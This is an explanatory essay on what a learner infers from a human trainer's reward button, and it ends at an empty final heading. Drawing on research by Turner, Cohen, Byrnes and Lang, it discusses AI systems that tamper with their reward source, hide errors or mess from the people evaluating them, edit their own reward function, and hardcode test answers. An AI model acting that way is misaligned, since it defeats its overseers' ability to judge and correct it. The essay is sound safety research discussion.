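# What a learner with a bias toward simple explanations infers from a human's reward button

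## The reward button and what its history leaves open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from reward. The agent acts and then receives a number, and a learning procedure changes the agent so that it gets higher numbers more often. In a video game, the number can be the score. Most household and office work has no score, so a person has to judge the agent's work and send back a verdict. The simplest way to do that is with a button that the person presses only when the work is good. In the broad sense, a reward button is any channel for sending such a verdict, including the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that the people who click the thumbs-up often have not seen the web pages the chatbot drew on.

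A learner with a long record of button presses can try to infer what its reward depended on, but the record usually fits several explanations. The reward may have depended on the work itself, on the person's opinion of the work, or only on the button being pressed. These explanations imply different choices about what to do next, and it is not obvious which one a learner with a bias toward simple explanations would infer, especially when the behaviour that leads to a press keeps changing.

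### Three weeks of presses

Suppose one person trains a household robot. In week one the robot clears the dinner table, putting each thing back in its cupboard or drawer. In week two it sorts the post, and in week three it waters the plants. Every evening the trainer checks the work and presses the button if the robot has done it properly. After three weeks, the trainer has pressed the button on, say, sixteen evenings and not on the other five.

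A reward hypothesis explains what the past button presses depended on and predicts the next one. Under the task hypothesis, reward depends on the state of the chores, such as whether things are in their places, the letters are sorted into piles and the soil is wet. Under the evaluator hypothesis, reward depends on the trainer, and the chores matter only because the trainer cares about them. Under the button hypothesis, reward depends on the signal itself, regardless of who or what sends it.

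On each of the sixteen good evenings, the robot did the job, the trainer approved, and the button was pressed. On the other five, none of these things happened. Each hypothesis therefore fits all twenty-one evenings, and another year of evenings like these would not show which one is correct.

Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki page *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* sets out much the same trio using a strawberry. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. Three concepts sort the examples correctly: "strawberry", "whatever makes the second person think it is a strawberry", and "any chain of events that ends with the button going down". A convincing plastic strawberry would fit the second and third concepts but not the first. A little robot that presses the button itself would fit only the third.

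### What the trainer wants and what the trainer believes

The evaluator hypothesis needs to be split in two, because "what the trainer judged good" can mean either what the trainer would want if fully informed or what the trainer believes and approves when pressing the button.

Lang and colleagues express the difference mathematically. In the standard model of human feedback, a person compares two courses of events, *s* and *s′*, with true worth *G*(*s*) and *G*(*s′*). The person picks *s* with probability σ(β(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s′*))), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference into a probability and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Given enough comparisons under that model, a learner can recover *G* up to an added constant. Lang and colleagues instead assume that the evaluator sees only an observation *o*, forms a belief about which events could have produced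 it, and scores *o* by the average worth of those events. A learner that still assumes the evaluator sees everything will recover how good events look to the evaluator. In their example, an AI assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant sends the error messages where the user will not see them, so the user prefers the clean log. The gap would close if the person already knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, because they could then give correct feedback without watching at all, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

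It is hard to infer a trainer's real wishes from button presses, even for a learner that allows for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a set of wishes paired with a planner that turns those wishes into behaviour, errors included. For any behaviour and any set of wishes, some planner connects the two. A trainer who presses the button after the robot has hidden the mess may want things put away and be mistaken, or may want a room that looks tidy and be correct. Preferring the simpler pair does not help much. For every sensible pair, they argue, there is another of about the same complexity with the wishes reversed and a planner that reliably does the opposite of what those wishes recommend. They conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about human reasoning that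 no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

There is also a gentler way for wish and belief to part. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will bring it about. If one of the plants is a cactus, the trainer who rewards daily watering is already rewarding a false belief about cacti, and week three is less innocent than it looked. (Assume from here on that the plants are ferns.)

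### Three cases without precedent

In week four the clutter comes back. The robot sweeps it off the table and under the rug, and the trainer glances in, sees a bare table and presses the button. The next day, while the trainer is out, the robot hits the button with its elbow as it turns round in the hall. Later that week it descales the kettle, a chore nobody has mentioned but the trainer would be glad of.

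| Reward depends on | Clutter under the rug, trainer fooled | Elbow hits the button | Kettle descaled for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task (the three known chores) | No reward | No reward | No reward |
| The trainer's informed wish | No reward | No reward | Reward |
| The trainer's belief at the time | Reward | No reward | Reward, once the trainer notices |
| The button | Reward | Reward | Reward only if a press follows |

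The entries for the task depend on its wording. The rug passes if the task is "a bare table" but fails if it is "things back in their places". The honest evenings of week one fit both wordings. Likewise, a learner that generalised from three chores to "useful housework" would expect a reward for the kettle.

The button row is also imprecise, but in a different way. "Reward comes when the button goes down" doesn't predict when the button will go down. To predict tonight's reward, the robot also needs an account of what makes the trainer press it, and that account will look much like the row above. Only a count of bits would show whether adding this account makes the button hypothesis longer or shorter than its rivals. It is also unclear what "the button" would refer to in unfamiliar circumstances. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers a machine strongly attached to a button on the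 wall and is unsure what it would do if it escaped human control. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons.

In two of these cases, the signal arrives even though some hypotheses predict it won't. The rug press counts against the hypotheses that the reward tracks the task or the informed wish, and the elbow press counts against every hypothesis except the button. A learner could keep the other hypotheses by treating the elbow press as an accident. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, the person at the button slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, and no fact about strawberries explains that label. One slip is easy to excuse, but each further one adds an exception that makes the explanation more complex.

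### Induction, simplicity and grue

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to a general rule, and so to unobserved cases. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the rule "expect the future to resemble the past" yields no predictions until somebody specifies in which respect, so the robot can't rely on that rule alone.

Goodman (1983) wrote in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that "regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." His example is a made-up colour word, *grue*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a certain time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. If every emerald examined before *t* is green, every one is also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two rules predict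 different colours for an emerald that nobody examines until after *t*.

Goodman answered the natural objection to grue, that its definition includes a date, by adding a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker it is green whose definition includes a date.

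The robot's record has the same problem. The hypothesis "reward follows the chores until the end of week three and the button's position after that" fits all twenty-one evenings. A bigger difficulty is that the ordinary task hypothesis already looks a bit like grue: table in week one, post in week two, plants in week three. Stating that schedule in English takes a dated list, but in a language with a single word for it, it would be as short as "approved".

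So a learner needs something besides the data. The usual proposal is a simplicity prior, which gives shorter explanations more credence before any data arrive. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes a version in which explanations are computer programs and a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an explanation ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's credence.

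Description length measures a hypothesis's mistakes as well as its complexity, both in bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a message from Alice to Bob. Both know the inputs (here, what happened each evening), and Alice must send the labels (press or no press). She first sends a model, which takes *L* bits, and then uses it to encode the labels, which takes −log<sub>2</sub> *Q* bits, where *Q* is the probability the model gave to the labels that occurred. The best model is the one with the smallest total. A press that the model predicted with certainty takes no bits to send, and one that it gave a probability of one in eight takes three. If every hypothesis predicts the twenty-one evenings perfectly, the labels take no bits under any of them, and the totals differ only in how many bits it takes to state each hypothesis. The task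 hypothesis fails to predict the elbow press, so its total goes up after that press.

This does not get rid of the grue problem, which Hutter lists among those that need more work. The green hypothesis seems simpler, but the grue hypothesis becomes the shorter one if grue and bleen are basic words. Changing the language shifts description lengths by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which a favourite explanation has the code "0" and all its rivals have enormously long codes. Hutter thinks that finding a "natural" language is the most important open problem in this theory of induction, and probably the hardest.

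Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People project "green" rather than "grue" because they have long used "green" successfully in predictions. For a machine, the counterpart would presumably be whatever concepts its design and earlier training have made easy for it to express, which would have to be found by experiment. Length may also be the wrong thing to measure. Yang and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether this kind of reasoning holds for large neural networks at all.

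### Three kinds of learner

So far the robot has been something that holds hypotheses. That is close to literally true of some learners and quite misleading about others.

A planner has a model of the world, uses it to predict how much reward each course of action would bring, and takes the best one. The Oxford researcher Michael Cohen describes reinforcement learning in these terms in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Hutter's AIXI is the idealised limit: it considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, weights each by the simplicity prior, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly. For a planner the reward hypothesis matters enormously, since the plan aims at whatever the model treats as the source of reward. A planner may also run its own experiments. Cohen imagines a box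 that displays a number and a camera that reads the number off and passes it on as reward. The agent could slip a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens, and would learn that reward follows the camera. (Cohen calls the model that points to the box distal and the one that points to the camera proximal.)

A reward model is a network that engineers fit to people's judgements so that it predicts how a person would score a behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the reward model to supply the reward for a separate agent, which separates learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it. The reward model doesn't plan or press buttons, so its hypothesis shows up only in its scores, for instance in whether it gives footage of the rug trick a high one. If its input never shows the button, the network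 can't directly represent "the button went down", only the things that tend to come before it.

An agent's policy is the rule or network by which it chooses its actions. Many training methods adjust the policy directly, strengthening whatever led to reward, without requiring the policy to represent reward at all. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, illustrates this with a robot whose trainer presses a button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the routines that spot rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button changes it and still have no tendency to press the button, because training never strengthened one. In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get reward, Turner points out that if the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red objects.

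The scope of this argument is disputed. Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without a model of the world. In the essay itself, he grants that AIXI is a reward maximiser and leaves open what happens when the policy starts out as a language model. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* is a request for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms those are.

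Predicting reward from something is different from pursuing that thing, though the two are often confused. If the trainer gets home at six and every press comes after that, the clock predicts reward very well, and a reward model that sees the time might rely on it heavily. A planner with a decent grasp of cause and effect would use the clock to forecast presses but would not wind it forward. A policy might just work in the evenings. A robot could also predict every press perfectly, including those made by an elbow, and still go on clearing tables when it could reach the button. Turner's test for a reward optimiser is therefore whether the agent reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

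Ordinary obedience gives little information about that choice. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* uses the analogy of a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer as long as that looks like the best way to get food. The dog becomes much less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when somebody has spilled the biscuits.

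## How people press a reward button when they teach

The trainer in the household example is unrealistically regular, pressing the button on every good evening and on no other, while only the chore changes. Real trainers tend to praise a skill while the learner is picking it up and then lose interest. They may also praise a beginner for a clumsy attempt and scold an expert for the same one. So the mix of behaviours they reward can change even though they still want the same things.

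### A press as a label on an action

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, was an early attempt to model the person pressing the button. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) reasoned that an attentive trainer thinks ahead before pressing. Someone watching a game of Tetris can see that a piece has landed badly long before the game ends. Because the trainer has already taken the consequences into account, the agent can treat the press as a label on what it has just done.

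A TAMER agent fits a model *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*), which predicts the feedback a person would give for action *a* in situation *s*, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It bases this choice only on the predicted feedback for its next action, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up all the future reward it expects, usually giving later reward less weight.

In experiments by Knox and Stone, nine people trained Tetris agents, using one key for positive feedback and another for negative. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. One program that learned from the game's own score cleared 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. Other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Nineteen more people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between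 two hills to build up speed. Their agents did better than a well-tuned automatic learner for about the first five attempts. The car acts roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to give feedback on each action, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Treating presses as labels evidently works over a handful of games. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further. TAMER makes no update when nobody presses a key, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. Knox and Stone also suspected that human feedback was "a moving target", since a trainer would probably expect more from a better agent. They did not test this, but they chose a learning rule that could revise its estimates with new presses.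 Such a rule can follow a change in the trainer's standards without representing the reason for it.

### Praise that depends on the learner's record

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action differently depending on the learner's past behaviour. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

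In the first two runs, each group's dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all three groups judged the same first step from the same square. They used a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

| What participants had seen so far | Mean feedback for the first step of the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Two bad runs | 9.8 | 24 |
| Two alright runs | −18.3 | −23.5 |
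| Two good runs | −10.8 | −18 |

Only the group with the bad dog differed reliably from the other two. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. Tiredness is a much less plausible explanation for a change from praise to punishment.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage function from reinforcement learning, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual, and *V*(*s*) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage measures how much better the action is than the learner's usual behavior.

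Suppose the household robot's trainer values leaving the dirty plates on the table at 0, carrying them to the counter at 5, and washing them and putting them away at 10. If the robot always leaves the plates on the table, carrying them to the counter has an advantage of +5 and putting them away has an advantage of +10. Once the robot always puts them away, those advantages fall to −5 and 0. The trainer's values haven't changed, but carrying the plates to the counter now earns blame instead of praise, and putting them away earns neither.

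The dog experiment doesn't fully fit this account. A dog that has always taken the detour is doing what it usually does, so the advantage of its first step should be about zero, yet the group with this dog gave the harshest average score. Perhaps the participants were also comparing the dog's route with the fast one they had been asking for, and were losing patience.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method on this idea called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It raises or lowers the probability of an action in proportion to the feedback, so positive feedback of any size makes the action more likely and no feedback leaves its probability unchanged. A co-author used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the simpler behaviours but kept forgetting them.

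To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying, and it moved forward. The earlier rapid rewards had led TAMER's model to predict a large reward for staying. The single press was smaller than predicted, so the model's estimate for staying fell below its estimate for moving.

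Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can perform sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version converges under all three (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*).

### How a rewarded step becomes a loop

A parent who gives a child sweets for using the toilet might expect the child to think "this is a good way to get sweets" or "this must be the right thing to do, since I got sweets for it". In the first case the reward is an incentive, and in the second it is a message about which action is correct. Ho, Cushman and colleagues draw this contrast in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). The difference matters because rewards that work well as messages can be terrible incentives.

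The test case is a dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top (up, up, right, right), and the other four tiles are garden. Suppose the owner praises each correct step (+0.5) and scolds each wrong one (−0.5). A dog that follows the path home earns four praises, for a total reward of 2, and training ends for the day.

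Another dog goes up twice and right once, then down twice through the garden and left to the tile where it began. It collects three praises on the path, two scoldings in the garden and a fourth praise for leaving the garden. The lap earns a total of +1, and the dog can repeat it. If a learner counts each step's reward at 99% of the one before, it values endless laps at about 17 and going home at about 2. If it counts each step's reward at only half the one before, it values the laps at 0.81 and going home at 0.94, so it goes home. A learner therefore prefers the laps if it gives enough weight to later rewards. A time limit doesn't necessarily remove the problem, since in a ten-step day the dog could do one lap and then walk home, for a total of 3.

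The same problem could arise with the household robot. If the trainer presses the button whenever a cup goes into the cupboard, and there is no penalty for taking a cup out, the robot can get presses all evening by taking out and putting away the same cup. It could do this even if button presses weren't its goal, because a planner that treats each act of putting something away as rewarding would also take the cup out again.

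### Whether people really teach this way

In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 39 participants judged single steps by 24 different virtual dogs, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The six-step lap earned an average of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants created at least one loop with a positive total reward somewhere on the grid. When the researchers asked, 35 of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, which suggests they didn't create these loops because they thought dogs were indifferent to such totals.

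Sixteen participants rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, so a learner could accumulate reward by pacing back and forth. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found only one participant whose feedback looked designed for a reward-maximiser. A repeat with 80 people gave similar results whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only verbal ones.

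Praise faded slowly as a dog improved. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog, which the researchers had programmed to improve whatever feedback it got. When the dog walked the six-step lap after two perfect days, participants still gave the lap +0.67 on average. In a longer version with 41 people, the lap came after seven perfect days, and participants gave it an average of +0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They still gave correct steps along the path an average of 0.43 each. Participants also followed the dog's progress closely. In the shorter version, their ratings of its ability correlated with its programmed ability at about 0.95 on average.

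In the third set of experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. In each of three studies, 180 people spent ten simulated days training a learner that ran one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind and inferred the most probable one. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were far more successful at teaching the learners that treated feedback as evidence to finish the task. The reward-maximisers exploited the praise for intermediate steps, and the more capable ones tended to be harder to teach because they were better at finding loops that earned this praise repeatedly.

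The maximisers could be taught, since a simulated teacher that gave a large reward at the door and punished backtracking succeeded with all six algorithms. The human teachers had an incentive to find such a scheme, because the researchers had told them that a bonus depended on how well the learner did alone afterwards. Yet they did not cut their rewards for intermediate steps any faster when a learner was exploiting those rewards. Ten simulated days is a short time, though, and someone training a real dog might eventually notice the problem.

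People seem to think about punishment in a similar way. In one of the four experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expected a harmless punishment that communicated something to work as well as a harmful one.

The detour experiment suggests a slower version of the loop. People who had watched two bad runs gave the same step 9.8, while people who had watched two good ones gave it −10.8. A learner that maximised presses over many weeks might benefit from getting worse now and then and being praised for recovering, provided the scolding for the lapse was mild. MacGlashan and colleagues did not test this, since their dog followed a script.

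### What trainers mean by not pressing

On five of the twenty-one evenings, the household robot did not do the job and the trainer did not press the button. If the trainer pressed the button less consistently, the robot would have to infer what a missing press meant.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that people use different training strategies, and that some use silence to tell the learner that an action was right or wrong. Their algorithms treat feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the target behaviour and the trainer's strategy. They report that interpreting silence correctly can significantly speed up learning.

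The meaning of a trainer's silence depends on the trainer's strategy. A trainer who praises 80% of correct actions and scolds 10% of wrong ones is silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, so silence is 4.5 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. If a trainer instead praises 10% of correct actions and scolds 80% of wrong ones, silence is 4.5 times as likely after a correct action. A learner that doesn't know which trainer it has can find out by comparing how often it receives praise and scolding.

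MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this approach still assumes feedback does not depend on the learner's current behaviour. If trainers stop giving feedback once a skill is established, silence might mean "wrong" early in training and "of course" later. A household trainer with a single reward button cannot scold, so silence has to carry both meanings.

### A fixed goal behind changing reactions

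People also react when they aren't trying to teach. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people's faces as they watched a simulated taxi. The taxi earned money for picking up passengers and lost it for hitting roadblocks or parked cars, and the viewers' pay depended on its earnings. The researchers trained a network to predict from a viewer's face which kind of event had just happened. On recordings held back from training, it ranked the three kinds of event better than chance. In live sessions with ten new viewers, nine of the taxis that learned from the viewers' faces did better than a random policy. Faces are an awkward substitute for a button, though, because smiles were common but had no strong connection with either good or bad events.

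Cui and colleagues assume that a person's reward function stays fixed over time. The person's reactions can still change, because they also depend on how the person understands the task and what they think the agent is doing. The researchers' network did not account for changes in the viewer's expectations, but they had each viewer drive the taxi before watching it so that fewer reactions would come from people still learning the game.

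The same assumption explains a household's record of presses that would otherwise look arbitrary. Suppose that early in week one the trainer presses when half the dishes are in the cupboard, and by the weekend only when the table is completely clear. In week two the robot still clears the table every night, but the trainer now presses when it sorts the post. A learner that assumes a fixed rule, that clearing the table earns a press, will expect presses in week two that never come. To keep that kind of rule, it can lower its estimate of what a clear table is worth, as the TAMER robot did with staying still, or add exceptions for particular dates, each of which makes the rule longer.

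Alternatively, the learner can suppose that the trainer has wanted the house in order all along and keeps track of what the robot can already do. That explains why half-finished work stopped earning presses and why the trainer moved on to the post. It also predicts that if the robot began leaving plates out in week five, the trainer would pay attention to the table again and might well press when it was clear. Under a rule that the table stopped counting in week two, neither the lapse nor the recovery would affect the presses.

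The learner's model of the teacher has to allow for human failings, because a wrong model can also mislead the learner. People teach simple concepts by example almost optimally, according to *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), but they do not generally teach like ideal Bayesian reasoners.

One alternative is to learn from data how behaviour relates to goals. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards the person was actually pursuing. They prove that with enough data, under standard assumptions, this does as well as any method could, even when the behaviour is clumsy or consists of gestures. But the kind of behaviour must stay the same between training and use. Button presses collected from people teaching beginners would probably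 not meet this condition once the learner became competent, unless the data covered whole courses of training and recorded the learner's progress as well as the presses.

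## The view that the learner settles on the task

Modelling a trainer's wishes, beliefs and habits of praise is a lot of work for a robot that only has to clear a table. Three weeks of button presses may leave it inclined to clear tables, sort post and water ferns, with no particular attitude to the trainer or the button. Turner makes the best-known argument for this outcome. He wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory while believing, as many textbooks say, that agents try to maximise reward. He now thinks this view confuses what reward does to a learner with what the learner wants.

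### What a press strengthens

In Turner's example of the robot that earns presses for binning rubbish, the robot's camera picks up a can on the floor. Some part of its network responds to rubbish and triggers a movement. Turner writes this as a rule that runs grasping routine 642 if the rubbish detector is active near the centre of the picture. The can goes into the bin and the trainer presses the button. The learning algorithm must then determine which of the computations that just ran contributed to the reward, a step called credit assignment, and it changes the network so that they run more readily in similar situations. Those computations were about cans and bins. The robot was not computing how to get a press, so the algorithm had no such computation to strengthen.

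REINFORCE, one of the two algorithms Turner names, makes the change like this:

θ ← θ + α · *R* · ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*)

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave to action *a* in situation *s*. The term beginning with ∇ is the direction to change those numbers to make the robot's action more probable. The reward *R* and the step size α only determine how far to change them. The formula doesn't give *R* to the policy as something to perceive or think about. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the associations with pleasure, and that name makes it much less natural to assume that the robot must want reward.

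The conclusion depends on what the network was computing when the reward came. Turner imagines someone who goes out for pizza thinking about friends and how close the shop is. The pleasure of the first bite strengthens those thoughts. If the person goes in thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the same process strengthens that thought, and they gradually become someone who does things for the reward.

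The argument also doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn to pursue the right part of the task. Turner expects a learner to pursue "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward", and many things correlate with a button press. For example, a game character that always found its prize at the right-hand edge of the screen may have learned only to run right.

### Learning about the button later

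Suppose that after some months the rubbish robot discovers that the button changes how it behaves, and considers pressing it. Turner gives two reasons why it might not. First, training has never strengthened a plan whose purpose was to get a press, so the robot has no learned tendency to follow one. Second, if the robot can predict its own training, it can foresee that pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing, and that it would then press the button instead of binning rubbish. If it aims to get rubbish binned, it therefore has a reason to stay away from the button, much as a person who loves their children has a reason not to try heroin. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope points out that the robot might still want to *control* the button, to stop anyone from changing its aims.

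The order of events matters a good deal, because if the robot's elbow hits the button in the first week, the update strengthens whatever the robot was doing and makes another press more likely. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. Some theorems guarantee convergence on a policy that maximises reward, but Turner replies that they assume far more exploration than any real agent would survive, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

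Turner also appeals to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who mostly care about other things. Cohen disputes the comparison in the interview with Hear This Idea. He argues that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live, so it has had no time to adapt anyone to sperm banks. A reinforcement learner with a model of the world can train on imagined situations, including ones where the usual signs of reward don't match the reward. This seems right, but only for learners that have such a model and use it in training. Turner describes the rubbish robot as learning only from cans it has actually picked up.

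### The chess program

Cohen expects advanced planners to interfere with the source of their reward, but he makes an exception for chess. A chess program could explain its rewards as "I get reward when I win". It could also suppose that it is on Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game, and that it gets reward when the computer records a win. Cohen thinks the second explanation is so much more complex that a rational planner would spend no time checking it. Checking would also be awkward, because the program can only move pieces and would have to use its pawns to signal to the people watching.

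Turner reaches the task hypothesis quite differently, by considering which computations the button presses reinforced. That argument would hold even if the learner had no preference for simplicity, whereas Cohen's depends entirely on that preference. Cohen thinks "it just wants to win" and "it believes reward comes from winning" describe the same program. He prefers the second description because it shows that for the learner to turn out this way, it would need an enormous built-in bias toward one explanation.

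The household robot is in a much less favourable position than the chess program because it can't do its chores without a model of rooms, objects and people, and the button is one of those objects. Once a learner has to represent that much of the world anyway, Cohen says, explaining the reward in terms of the physical equipment adds little complexity.

### When the rewarded work keeps changing

On Turner's account, three weeks of training naturally produces a list of separate drives. Crumbs trigger clearing, envelopes trigger sorting, and dry soil triggers watering. The robot does not need to know why the chores changed from week to week. It has no drive to descale the kettle, and it will keep clearing the table in week two whether or not anyone still presses the button for it.

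The alternative is a single rule, such as "do what the current instruction says". Suppose the trainer leaves a note each evening naming a chore, and presses the button only if the robot has done it. Clearing the table is then rewarded only on the nights the note names it, while reading the note and acting on it is rewarded every night. If there are forty chores and each is rewarded twenty-five times, the presses strengthen table-clearing 25 times and note-reading 1,000 times. Varying the chores therefore favours whatever computation all the rewarded evenings have in common.

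Wanting a press could also be such a computation, as Turner acknowledges. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, he writes, each kind of task strengthens only its own skill, but both might strengthen thoughts about reward. He answers that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities, and that a desire for reward is only one of the motives that would lead an agent to do them. That is true, but it doesn't tell us which motive will dominate. If the robot is already both reading notes and thinking about presses in week one, all 1,000 updates can strengthen both habits.

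What the learner brings to training therefore matters. In 2022 Turner thought an untrained agent had no more reason to think "this will get me reward" than "this will make the wall blue". In a later reassessment on his site, TurnTrout, he withdraws that argument for language models, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. That text may also include claims that clever AIs always seek reward, which could lead the models to do so. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't make it a system's main aim.

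Two findings encourage Turner. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, researchers gradually led a Claude model towards editing its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Training a language model to follow instructions also generalises a long way, as one would hope if variety teaches the note-reading rule. The first finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can choose its actions for the sake of reward without editing the reward function, and Turner concedes that nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is doing this.

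Cohen raises a different problem with varied work. He imagines an agent that plays one video game fifty times, then moves to another, and so on. To do well, it must quickly learn what counts as success in each new game, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It can then tamper with that observation. Similarly, a robot with the single rule of doing whatever the note on the fridge says handles new chores much better than one with a list of drives, but its behaviour depends on the note. It might write itself an easy one, and a history of genuine notes would not settle whether it should.

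### When the trainer is fooled

In week four the robot swept the clutter under the rug and the trainer pressed the button. Turner's own mechanism implies that this press strengthened the sweeping. If the robot is rewarded this way often enough, it may come to care about tables that look clear.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of planning agents, develops this objection in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He objects to any reward that depends only on what an outside observer can see, which includes nearly all rewards now in use. Under such a reward, a penalty for stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught stealing. If the trainer misses some offences, training reinforces "follow the rules" only some of the time, but it always reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it".

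Suppose the robot puts everything away on 80 evenings out of 100 and hides things under the rug on the other 20, and the trainer lifts the rug on five of those. The trainer presses the reward button on 95 evenings. The explanation "reward follows things being in their places" is wrong about the 15 evenings when the trainer didn't look under the rug, while "reward follows the table looking clear to the trainer" fits all 100, provided the robot knows when the trainer will check.

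Byrnes doubts that a bias towards simplicity would help, even though the honest rule is shorter. A program that plays Pac-Man can learn that touching ghosts is bad except when they turn blue, because touching blue ghosts earns reward. He grants that a preference for short rules could break a tie when there is no evidence either way, but here the robot has evidence from fifteen successful evenings with the rug.

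Byrnes thinks that if the trainer set traps, leaving the robot apparently alone with a rug and scolding it afterwards, the robot would mostly learn to recognise traps. He compares this to buying a bad scone, which teaches you about that shop's scones but doesn't change your liking for good ones. Likewise, a prisoner whom guards catch and punish for several escape attempts still wants to leave, and if the guards die in a riot, he will get on a bus waiting outside.

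Turner would say that none of this contradicts his thesis. He distinguishes reward optimisation, where a system pursues the signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, where it finds an unintended way of producing output that scores well, such as writing the expected answers to software tests straight into the code. He agrees that language models do the second, and says his essay was only about the first. But this leaves the task hypothesis with less support than it first seemed to have, because the robot could be indifferent to the button, as Turner predicts, and still not care where the clutter goes.

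### Hiding the button

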